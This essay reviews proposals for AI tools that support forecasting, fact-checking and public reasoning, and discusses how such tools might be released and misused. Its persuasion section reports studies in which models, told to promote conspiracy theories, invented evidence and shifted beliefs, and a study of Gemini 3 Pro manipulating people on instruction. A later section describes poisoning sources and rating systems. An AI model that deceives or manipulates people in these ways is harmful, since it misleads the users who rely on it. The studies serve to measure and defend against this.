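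The objection is weakest for the projects most likely to become obsolete. If a company would have built the same thing a month later, an outside group can speed up AI by at most about a month, and the project's benefit lasts only about that long too. The worrying projects are those that companies would not otherwise do soon and that make a model better at almost everything. A new method of training models to plan might be one, but a truthfulness benchmark probably isn't, though a company could still use it to make a more capable product.

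### What would settle the disagreement

For scaffolds, a fairly cheap experiment would go a long way. Researchers could take a scaffold designed for one model, wait for the next model, and test both with and without it on the same new questions. These Brier scores are invented:

| | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| New model | 0.104 | 0.103 |

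Here the scaffold improves the old model's score by 0.015 but the new one's by only 0.001, so the bitter lesson applies. If the new model had scored 0.089 with the scaffold, the gain would still have been 0.015, and the product would have improved with the model, as Todd wants. About 180 questions would be enough to distinguish a gain of 0.015 from zero if the difference in squared error between the versions with and without the scaffold typically varies by 0.1 from question to question.

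Even the invented result in the table would not refute Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, because the old model with the scaffold was almost as good as the new model alone. If the new model came out nine months after the scaffold, the scaffold's users would have had better forecasts for those nine months. Researchers could record this interval for many tools. If it is usually shorter than the time people take to start using a new tool, the ordering argument would fail for most scaffolds.

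Settling this for judgement would require testing several generations of models on a larger version of TASTE. About 370 pairs, four times the present number, would reduce the margin of error from 10 points to 5. If new models matched the researchers' 77 per cent without special training, that skill could reasonably be left to the AI companies. If scores stayed near chance while general benchmarks kept rising, there would be a strong case for collecting expert judgements now, because that takes human time that more computing power cannot replace.

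## Who should have the tools first, and what misuse could follow

The lists differ on who should get the tools first. Finnveden would start with the few people whose decisions about AI matter most. The annotation tools and the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship are meant for the wider public. Forethought expects many of the benefits to reach the public through organisations such as newspapers and online platforms.

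### Leaders, the public or go-betweens

In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden gives two reasons to concentrate on AI companies and governments. They will probably have the strongest models first, so they could improve forecasting and analysis faster than anyone else. Their mistakes would also do the most damage. If 50 people decide whether to release a dangerous system, a tool that those 50 trust could do more good than one with a million ordinary users. Finnveden wants to impress these people early so that they start investing. He leans weakly towards developing the tools outside government first, because officials are slow to work with.

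The best argument for giving the tools to the public is that a small group with much better foresight could use it against everyone else. Forethought calls its forecasting and strategy tools "double-edged swords" and thinks they are most likely to do good if many people have them. For example, voters who can see the same forecast as a minister can question a decision that ignores it.

Another reason annotation tools need a large audience is that they deter misleading statements only if exposure loses the speaker more support than the statement gains. In the earlier invented example, a misleading claim gained a politician 10 points of support and exposure lost 50. If only one voter in ten saw the exposure, the loss would fall to 5 points, and the politician would still come out ahead even if the tool caught every false claim. At least one voter in five would have to see the exposure for the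 loss to match the gain.

Go-betweens could supply that audience. In its sketches of annotation tools, Forethought compares go-betweens to weather forecasters, who use satellite data that almost nobody else looks at. A newspaper's journalists would also have more time than most readers to catch a tool's mistakes. But readers would see only what the newspaper published, and people who distrust the newspaper would probably distrust its forecasts too.

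These positions overlap. Finnveden also wants access to spread quickly, and thinks AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need the most powerful tools at about the same time so that they can check each other. The positions differ mainly on the first year or two and on the risk that the wider release never comes. A company with an unusually good forecasting system, for example, has an obvious reason to keep it private.

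### Getting people to use them

Forethought acknowledges that the main difficulty with public tools is that they do the most good when they reach many people, but most people will not care enough to look for them. Vaintrob raised the same worry in a 2025 podcast about *AI Tools*, after suggesting a system that grades pundits. She preferred to improve the products people already use. For example, companies might compete on a benchmark that measures how well informed their chatbots leave people.

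Building a tool into a platform, as X did with Community Notes, avoids having to persuade each reader to use it. But the platform has to agree, and one that earns money from exciting but misleading posts may refuse. Forethought also imagines a product that sells like antivirus software. The comparison is a little optimistic, because people know they don't want a virus, whereas a manipulative article may seem to confirm what they already thought.

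Starting with experts looks more practical. Forethought suggests peer reviewers who check citations, legislative staff who assess proposals, and journalists who need to know which claims to investigate. They already do this work by hand, so a tool that saves them an hour would be useful immediately. They are also better able than casual users to notice when the tool is wrong.

Organisations present a different problem, because a tool can help an organisation without helping anyone who could buy it. Forethought therefore recommends finding an internal champion who is willing to risk their reputation and budget on the tool. For example, an official who persuades a department to use a forecasting bot will be blamed if it fails, but the minister may get the credit if it does well. The official would be wise to start with something like delivery dates for building projects, where forecasts resolve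 within months and a mistake would not cause a scandal.

### The slow uptake of human forecasting

Human forecasting is a discouraging precedent. Finnveden acknowledges that it has not "taken off", despite the superforecasters' record. He guesses that assigning probabilities and keeping score help, but not enough for newcomers who do this to outperform experienced professionals who don't. Professions have therefore faced little pressure to change, and their cultures change slowly.

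He expects AI forecasting to do better. AI developers already measure performance with numbers, so having an AI give probabilities and scoring them requires no persuasion. AI will also eventually have so many advantages over human experts that organisations will have strong incentives to switch to it.

AI tools make numerical forecasts easier to produce, but they don't change the culture of the people who receive them. A minister who never asked superforecasters for a probability may not want one from a bot either. The argument from incentives is stronger, and falling prices support it. An $8 forecast that takes minutes should spread quickly if organisations ignored superforecasters because they were slow and expensive, but it will change little if managers ignored them because they disliked being contradicted by somebody with a better record.

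Researchers could find out which explanation is right by following organisations that try a bot and recording how many still consult it a year later and how often a forecast changes a decision. Finnveden doubts that demonstrations of forecasting will impress leaders much, since they may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is.

### Trust before the answers are known

Finnveden's "veil of ignorance" is also an argument for winning trust early. In his January 2024 list for Forethought, he hopes people will learn to trust good methods, and say so publicly, before they know what AI will conclude on controversial topics. Suppose two parties agree to let an independent agency use AI to estimate how a higher minimum wage would affect jobs. The party that dislikes the result can still reject it, but it will have to explain what was wrong with a method it had already accepted.

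DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether distrust makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The conversation still moved this group's beliefs towards the truth, but by 28 per cent less than for people who read a neutral message.

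This supports building trust early, though it also suggests that a tool can remain mostly effective under political attack. One short message is a mild attack, and years of accusations from a party's own leaders could do more damage. DiGiuseppe and Robison also note that politicians increasingly describe language models as taking sides. The veil is therefore already lifting for general chatbots, and most of the specialised tools run on the same models.

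Researchers could test Finnveden's argument directly by having one group decide whether to accept a method before seeing its answer to a controversial question, and another group decide afterwards. If people in the first group who disliked the answer dropped the method as quickly as people in the second group rejected it, committing early would have little benefit.

### Foresight for people with bad aims

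Forethought worries that better strategic tools could help people plan ways to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. A company that wanted to hide a safety problem could simulate a regulator's response to a hundred cover stories and choose the one most likely to work. Giving the regulator the same simulator would help, but the company would need only one story that the regulator failed to anticipate. Wide access works better against plans that depend on surprise, such as an attempt to seize power, because a public warning could be enough to stop them.

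Wide access may also be less equal than it sounds. If a tool keeps improving as users spend more on computing power, Forethought expects the rich to get better foresight and use it to outmanoeuvre others. Suppose every tenfold increase in spending improved a bot's Brier score by 0.005. Spending $8,000 on a question instead of $8 would then improve the score by 0.015, nearly as much as models were improving in a year, and the public version would stay about a year behind. If extra spending stopped helping after the first $8, this objection would mostly not apply. Researchers could test this by running one bot on the same live questions with budgets of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000.

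People may also trust the tools too much. Much of what would help a tool spread, such as a place in everyone's search results or a good record on ordinary questions, would also encourage people to believe it on questions where it has no record. Forethought wants developers to publish where their systems do badly. If only a few leaders have an overrated tool, its errors affect few decisions, but very important ones. If everyone has it, a whole society may make the same mistake at once, with few people still forming their own views.

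### How far AI can persuade people

A persuasive chatbot can look like a research assistant rather than propaganda. Several large experiments since 2025 have measured how well chatbots persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 models about 707 political issues. On average, the models moved people's agreement with a statement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeals to moral values. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than one point.

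The researchers also combined the most effective methods. They estimated that this would raise the effect to 15.9 points, with 29.7 per cent of the AI's factual claims inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent on average. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that models making many claims may run out of reliable facts.

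The most important result for the release of tools concerns a small open model of the kind many people could run on a laptop. The researchers had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, level with a much larger commercial model. Restricting the best models to a few trusted users would therefore not keep strong persuasion out of other hands. However, a laptop alone would not have been enough, because the model that chose the replies was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations.

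*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI was more persuasive than every group, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the fundraisers raised donations by about 7p per person and AI by 21p.

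Speed seems to explain most of AI's advantage in changing opinions. AI wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

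This is a problem for any plan that relies on the public to judge AI advice unaided, and it strengthens the case for go-betweens who have time to check that advice. It also suggests a compromise between wide and narrow release. A platform could let anyone use AI to campaign but limit how fast and how much the AI writes to each person. But the same limit would probably make honest corrections less effective.

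Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that even if every campaign can use the same AI, its maker can decide which positions it will argue for. Having several competing suppliers may therefore matter as much as having many users.

AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with a campaign's chatbot is therefore a fairly small danger. But an assistant that somebody consults every day could renew the effect each time, which could give the company that supplies it far more influence.

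### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. In the second, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and packing the conversation with information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

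A campaign with a long list of supporters would therefore gain more from the same AI than a new group with no list, so giving both access would not make them equal. Because the researchers paid their participants, they think the main obstacle for either may be getting people to have the conversation at all. The makers of public fact-checkers face the same obstacle. If few people will volunteer for ten minutes of political discussion with a chatbot, both propaganda and fact-checking will depend on products that people already use for something else.

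### Persuasion presented as help

The clearest evidence on misleading help comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a model with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when AI argued against it. An ordinary version of the same model had similar effects. People rated the misleading AI as more informative and more collaborative, and they trusted AI more afterward. This may be partly because it encouraged a suspicion they already had, as a flattering chatbot would.

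Newer models behaved very differently from each other when the researchers told them to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence:

| Model | Change in belief, in points | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Of the three models that mostly followed their instructions, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect, so a fact-checker that looks only for false sentences could miss the most persuasive case.

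Two of the findings favour wide release with good safeguards. Telling the older model to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and hardly changed its power to argue against them. And after a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But participants received this correction immediately from the experimenters, whereas people outside a laboratory would first have to notice that they needed one.

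Telling a chatbot to be truthful is not a complete defence either. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), chatbots changed voters' preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland by more than video advertisements typically do. Nature Asia (2025) quotes two commentators who warn that such chatbots can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to be truthful, because a model may have more information about one side than the other.

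Testing a tool before release takes more than counting the manipulative techniques it uses. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The model could change beliefs and behaviour when told to manipulate people, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A rhetoric highlighter could therefore mark many techniques that fool nobody. Results also differed between topics and countries, so a company that tested an adviser on British voters would know little about its effect on Indian investors. This is a reason to release the adviser in stages.

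### What would decide between wide and narrow release

These experiments mostly gave AI to only one side. How to release the tools depends more on what happens when the people being persuaded have AI help too. Researchers could have a persuasive AI try to mislead people, give some of them an assistant that checks its claims, and vary how good each system is. If a weaker assistant protects people from a stronger persuader, giving everyone a basic version would be enough. If the assistant has to be as strong as the persuader, the public would need access to the best models, and a long period of private use by companies or governments would be dangerous.

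Local councils would be a good place to test who should get forecasting and planning tools first. In some councils, the ruling party would get the tool six months before the opposition, and in others both would get it at the same time. Independent reviewers who did not know which group each council was in could then compare the councils' decisions and count the misleading claims each side made about them. If decisions were better where the ruling party got the tool first, that would support starting with leaders, at least when their aims are ordinary. If those ruling parties instead used the six months to hide bad news more skilfully, the case for giving rivals access at the same time would be much stronger.

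## What none of the lists proposes

Funders and builders may assume these lists cover the whole field and overlook ideas the lists omit. An idea counts as missing if none of the seven main lists develops it into a project somebody could take up. A passing mention counts only as a near miss. The same test applies to two other detailed documents, Coefficient Giving's call for proposals and Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*. The test does not cover the fellowship's companion site, which may contain some of these ideas.

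| Candidate | Nearest proposal | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying people to find new facts | Credit for people whose information improves a forecast | *Hackathon categories* | Missing |
| Trials on real decisions | Testing in practice whether a method earns trust | Forethought, *Project ideas* | Missing |
| Protection against shared models failing together | Rival groups training their own truth-seeking AI | Forethought, *What's Important* | Missing |
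| Defence against poisoned sources and ratings | Detecting groups that cite each other to look credible | Forethought, *Design sketches* | Partly proposed |
| Owning, funding and correcting shared databases | Public databases that record versions and objections | Forethought, *Design sketches* | Partly proposed |
| Other languages and poorer countries | Accepting applicants from anywhere | Coefficient Giving | Missing |
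| Ranking by cost and effect | Naming two favourite projects | Forethought, *Project ideas* | Missing |
| Conditions for giving up | Reasons against one project | *Hackathon categories* | Missing |

### Facts nobody has published

Nearly all the proposed tools work with information that somebody has already written down. Suppose an AI company skips a safety test before releasing a model, then says that testing went well. If a thousand articles repeat that statement, a provenance tracer can correctly follow them all back to it, but somebody still has to talk to the staff to learn that it is false.

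A forecasting bot that had read everything public might put the chance that a test was skipped at 50 per cent, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. If a reporter then investigated and was right nine times in ten, the bot could move to 90 or 10 per cent, improving its expected score to 0.09. That gain of 0.16 is ten times the average improvement the Forecasting Research Institute estimated for a year of progress in AI models. As analysis gets easier, missing facts more often limit the accuracy of forecasts.

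Ben Goldhaber's entry in *Hackathon categories* comes closest to filling this gap. Its scores might lead an engineer to share something they already know, but the scores wouldn't fund a month of interviews. Ozzie Gooen's *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* names data collection as a main component of AI forecasting systems. Forethought's 2026 follow-up suggests recording researchers' discussions and gathering human judgements about wise decisions. Those records would help train AI to reason well, but would add little to what people know about current events. *AI Tools* does recommend pandemic monitoring, though as protection against one danger.

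Journalism funders already do some of this work. In 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, invited journalists and researchers across Europe to apply for its fifth reporting fellowship. It listed the expansion of AI infrastructure and technology executives' influence in public administrations as pressing topics. The lists understandably leave out reporting because they cover AI tools, but a funder who wants better-informed decisions about AI could pay for both tools and reporting.

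### Whether decisions improve

An accurate tool may have no effect on what people do. For example, a ministry's bot might correctly forecast that a new computer system will probably be late, but officials might see the forecast only after signing the contract for the system. The bot would still do well in any test of its answers. It could even make decisions worse if officials stopped consulting engineers who had information the bot lacked.

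Finnveden's January 2024 list for Forethought proposes tests on difficult questions. It also suggests that the best way to check a plan for making AI trustworthy would be to try it in a real organisation. In this field trial, researchers would see whether the organisation gained trust and whether it could still mislead outsiders. Coefficient Giving judged applications partly by how much they might improve high-stakes decisions, but didn't ask applicants to measure the improvement afterwards.

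A trial of whether a bot improves decisions would have to be large. Suppose 40 per cent of a government's building projects finish late, and a bot would reduce that to 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 350 projects with the bot and 350 without it. That is too many for a hackathon, and decisions about transformative AI will be too rare and too different from each other for such a trial. A trial on routine decisions could still show whether officials act on forecasts at all.

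At least one funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was familiar with randomised controlled trials, which it gave as an example in a separate call for a wide range of AI research. Omitting them is harder to excuse in the later call, which offered up to two years of funding, than in a document for a one-day event.

### When every tool makes the same mistake

Tools that run on the same few models can make the same mistake, and a user who saw a forecasting tool, a fact-checker and a decision coach agree on it would become more confident that it was right.

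Suppose each tool misses 10 per cent of errors. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same error only 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of each tool's misses come from a flaw in the shared model. The chance that all *n* tools miss an error is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

where *c* is the chance that the shared model misses it, here 5 per cent, and *q* is the chance that a tool misses it for reasons of its own, here about 5.3 per cent. With three tools the result is 5.01 per cent, fifty times the independent figure. Adding more tools could never bring it below 5 per cent.

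Finnveden's August 2024 essay for Forethought suggests that rival groups could train their own AI systems. This would help with political bias, but the groups could converge on the same error if they used much of the same training data. Todd uses "independence" to mean freedom from the companies' influence, and his advice to benefit from each new model would tend to lead everyone to use the same one.

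Some of the other suggestions could make the problem worse. Forethought thinks its other annotation tools could eventually become components of provenance tracing. That would save work, but a wrong reliability score would also distort the assessment of every claim that cites the speaker. The newsletter reader who asked Forethought for a model with open training data wanted all these projects to use it. Outsiders could find its biases more easily, but any they missed would affect every tool.

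As a basic defence, builders could publish which model each tool uses, check important answers with a model from another company, and record how often the two models make the same mistake. Cassi AI already combines several models' forecasts. Tools meant to become infrastructure for a whole society should take these steps, though a first prototype can do without them.

### Deliberate attacks

Wedgewood Polls, the fake pollster of the 2026 midterms, shows how an attacker could get past a provenance tracer. The tracer would have followed the citations back to Wedgewood and found a poll that looked genuine and had reputable users.

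The lists propose partial defences against poisoned sources. Forethought's provenance tracer would look for "citation cartels", whose members cite each other to look more credible. Coefficient Giving asked for tests of whether AI can spot false claims in texts written to deceive it.

None of the lists proposes a defense against attacks on ratings. Forethought's sketch of a public database doesn't explain how to stop a company from endorsing its own studies through 500 fake accounts. X's agreement rule would stop a crude attack, because accounts that always vote together look like one camp. But an attacker could spend months building two sets of accounts with opposite voting records, then have both approve the same false note.

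None of the lists proposes paying people to attack a rating system before its launch by feeding its AI bad evidence. The experiments in Finnveden's August essay for Forethought would not test for this kind of attack, because they use a deliberately misleading AI adviser, whereas an outside attacker would not tamper with the AI itself.

A reader raised the general problem in February 2026 under the forum post by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, pointing out that software on the web nearly always has to survive constant hostile input. The reader also expected unmoderated notes to become so annoying that people would stop reading them, and thought that voting systems like Reddit's need larger crowds than most pages attract. The reader proposed giving prominence only to notes from a person's own network. This would keep out many fake accounts but lose the main strength of Community Notes, which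 is that people see corrections their opponents accept.

Even if nobody bothers to attack a tool with no users, builders who let anyone endorse a source from the start may find it hard to take that right away after an attack.

### Who looks after the records

Forethought proposes a way to correct a shared database, through objections and a record of earlier versions, but none of the lists covers who would own such a database or pay for it ten years later.

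Without maintenance, it would deteriorate faster than its builders might expect. Suppose 3 per cent of entries go out of date each year because a journal retracts a study or a website moves a page. After five years, 14 per cent of entries would be out of date, and only 22 per cent of ten-link chains would still have every link up to date.

The closest suggestions concern starting a project or choosing who should build it. Forethought's 2026 follow-up favours organisations whose incentives match the public good, and calls for an open record that could settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. Coefficient Giving preferred to fund evaluations whose websites would add new AI models, but its typical grant was to last six months to two years. When a newsletter reader asked Forethought how to get the tools built, a reply pointed to the Future of Life Foundation and other incubators, which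 mostly help start new projects.

New funding seems likely to have the same bias. EA Funds, a grantmaker, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will support forecasting among other fields. It promises to fund early-stage work quickly and to tolerate failure. Such funding suits an experiment much better than a public record, whose users need to know that it will still exist in 2040.

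Funders' records can be temporary too. Coefficient Giving says it will maintain the page about its closed Forecasting Fund until the end of 2026. A provenance tracer that relied on the page might lose its evidence after that unless somebody had saved a copy.

Wikipedia shows that a shared database can last for decades. A non-profit foundation runs it, mostly on donations, and volunteers correct it. This model may be hard to copy, because Wikipedia can raise money from its many readers, while a database that mainly serves other programs would have few human visitors. A list for people building prototypes can reasonably leave out long-term funding and maintenance, but the omission is more serious in a plan for infrastructure that other tools will depend on.

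### People the tools would miss

None of the lists proposes a version of its tools for people who read languages other than English or live outside rich countries. Coefficient Giving accepted applications from almost anywhere, and the Future of Life Foundation gave its fellows a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, but both choices concern the people who build the tools rather than the people who would use them.

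Language already affects the quality of AI answers. In the study that Gardner presents, chatbots failed to answer questions about voting more than twice as often when the questions were in Spanish as when the same questions were in English. The models' abilities are only part of the problem, since Preseen's bot could read election results in Amharic.

A tool that depends on volunteers also needs enough of them in each language. R Street found that X's AI notes received 304 ratings for each one displayed. At that rate, a language with 100 volunteers who each rated three notes a day would get about one displayed note a day. Rumours during an election could easily outnumber the corrections, and readers might assume that a post without a note was accurate. The reader who commented on the post by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggested showing how many other users had viewed a page. People could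 then tell when a page had no correction because few users had seen it.

The agreement rule may also need changing. In a country divided by both religion and region, a single number for each rater's viewpoint might not capture both divisions, so a note that offends people in one region could pass as broadly acceptable.

Starting in English is reasonable for a prototype, because most of the builders and their test users speak it, but it fits the longtermists' aims less well. Finnveden's example of a hard question is a US-China deal on AI. If only the American side had forecasts and fact-checks tested in its own language, the two governments could still disagree about the danger, and the Chinese side would have good reason to distrust the American tools.

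### What to do first and when to stop

No list ranks its proposals by cost and expected effect, although a founder with one year or a funder with a few million dollars can't pursue every idea. Finnveden named two favourites in January 2024, but listed the projects in his August essay for Forethought in "no particular order". Forethought's *Design sketches* estimate the cost of writing a note or checking an hour's reading, but not how many false beliefs the notes and checks would prevent. Coefficient Giving judged applications by their chance of success and likely effect, but didn't assess its own examples this way.

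Even a rough ranking could show which facts matter most. In this invented comparison, benefits are in arbitrary points:

| | Truthfulness benchmark | Forecasting bot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Chance that it works | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that companies or leaders respond | 30% | 5% |
| Benefit if they do | 10 points | 100 points |
| Expected benefit per $1 million | 9 points | 4 points |

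The benchmark ranks first, but if leaders had a 15 per cent chance of responding to the bot, the bot's expected benefit would rise to 12 points and it would rank first instead. A funder should therefore find out how often leaders act on forecasts before paying for either project.

Finnveden's example of how to publish AI research is GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. GiveWell can often draw on trials, but there are few measurements of how tools like those on the lists affect decisions. That is a good reason not to publish precise scores. A ranking could also discourage unexpected proposals, and Coefficient Giving wrote that some of the best projects on sound reasoning might not resemble its examples. A list could still rank its ideas in a few broad groups and give reasons for the order.

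The lists offer even less guidance on when to give up. *Hackathon categories* gives reasons not to start a sycophancy test. Todd advises founders to try an idea on a small scale and improve it, while Forethought would keep refining a reliability tracker until engaged reviewers trusted its judgements. Neither mentions a result that should end the work. Finnveden comes closest, as he hopes that AI companies' staff could take over from outside projects that can no longer compete.

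None of the lists gives conditions for quitting a project, which is a natural omission in lists meant to attract people to a new field. Such conditions matter more for tools that need the public's trust, because a mediocre tool could keep its users after better ones appear, as Forethought itself warns. By then its staff and funders would also have reasons to continue.

In the earlier example of the misleading politician, a fact-checking tool rewards honesty only if its detection rate is more than 20 percentage points above its rate of false accusations. Before launch, the team could promise to close the tool if independent tests after a year found a smaller difference. Medical researchers already do something similar when they agree, before a trial begins, which results would make them stop it.
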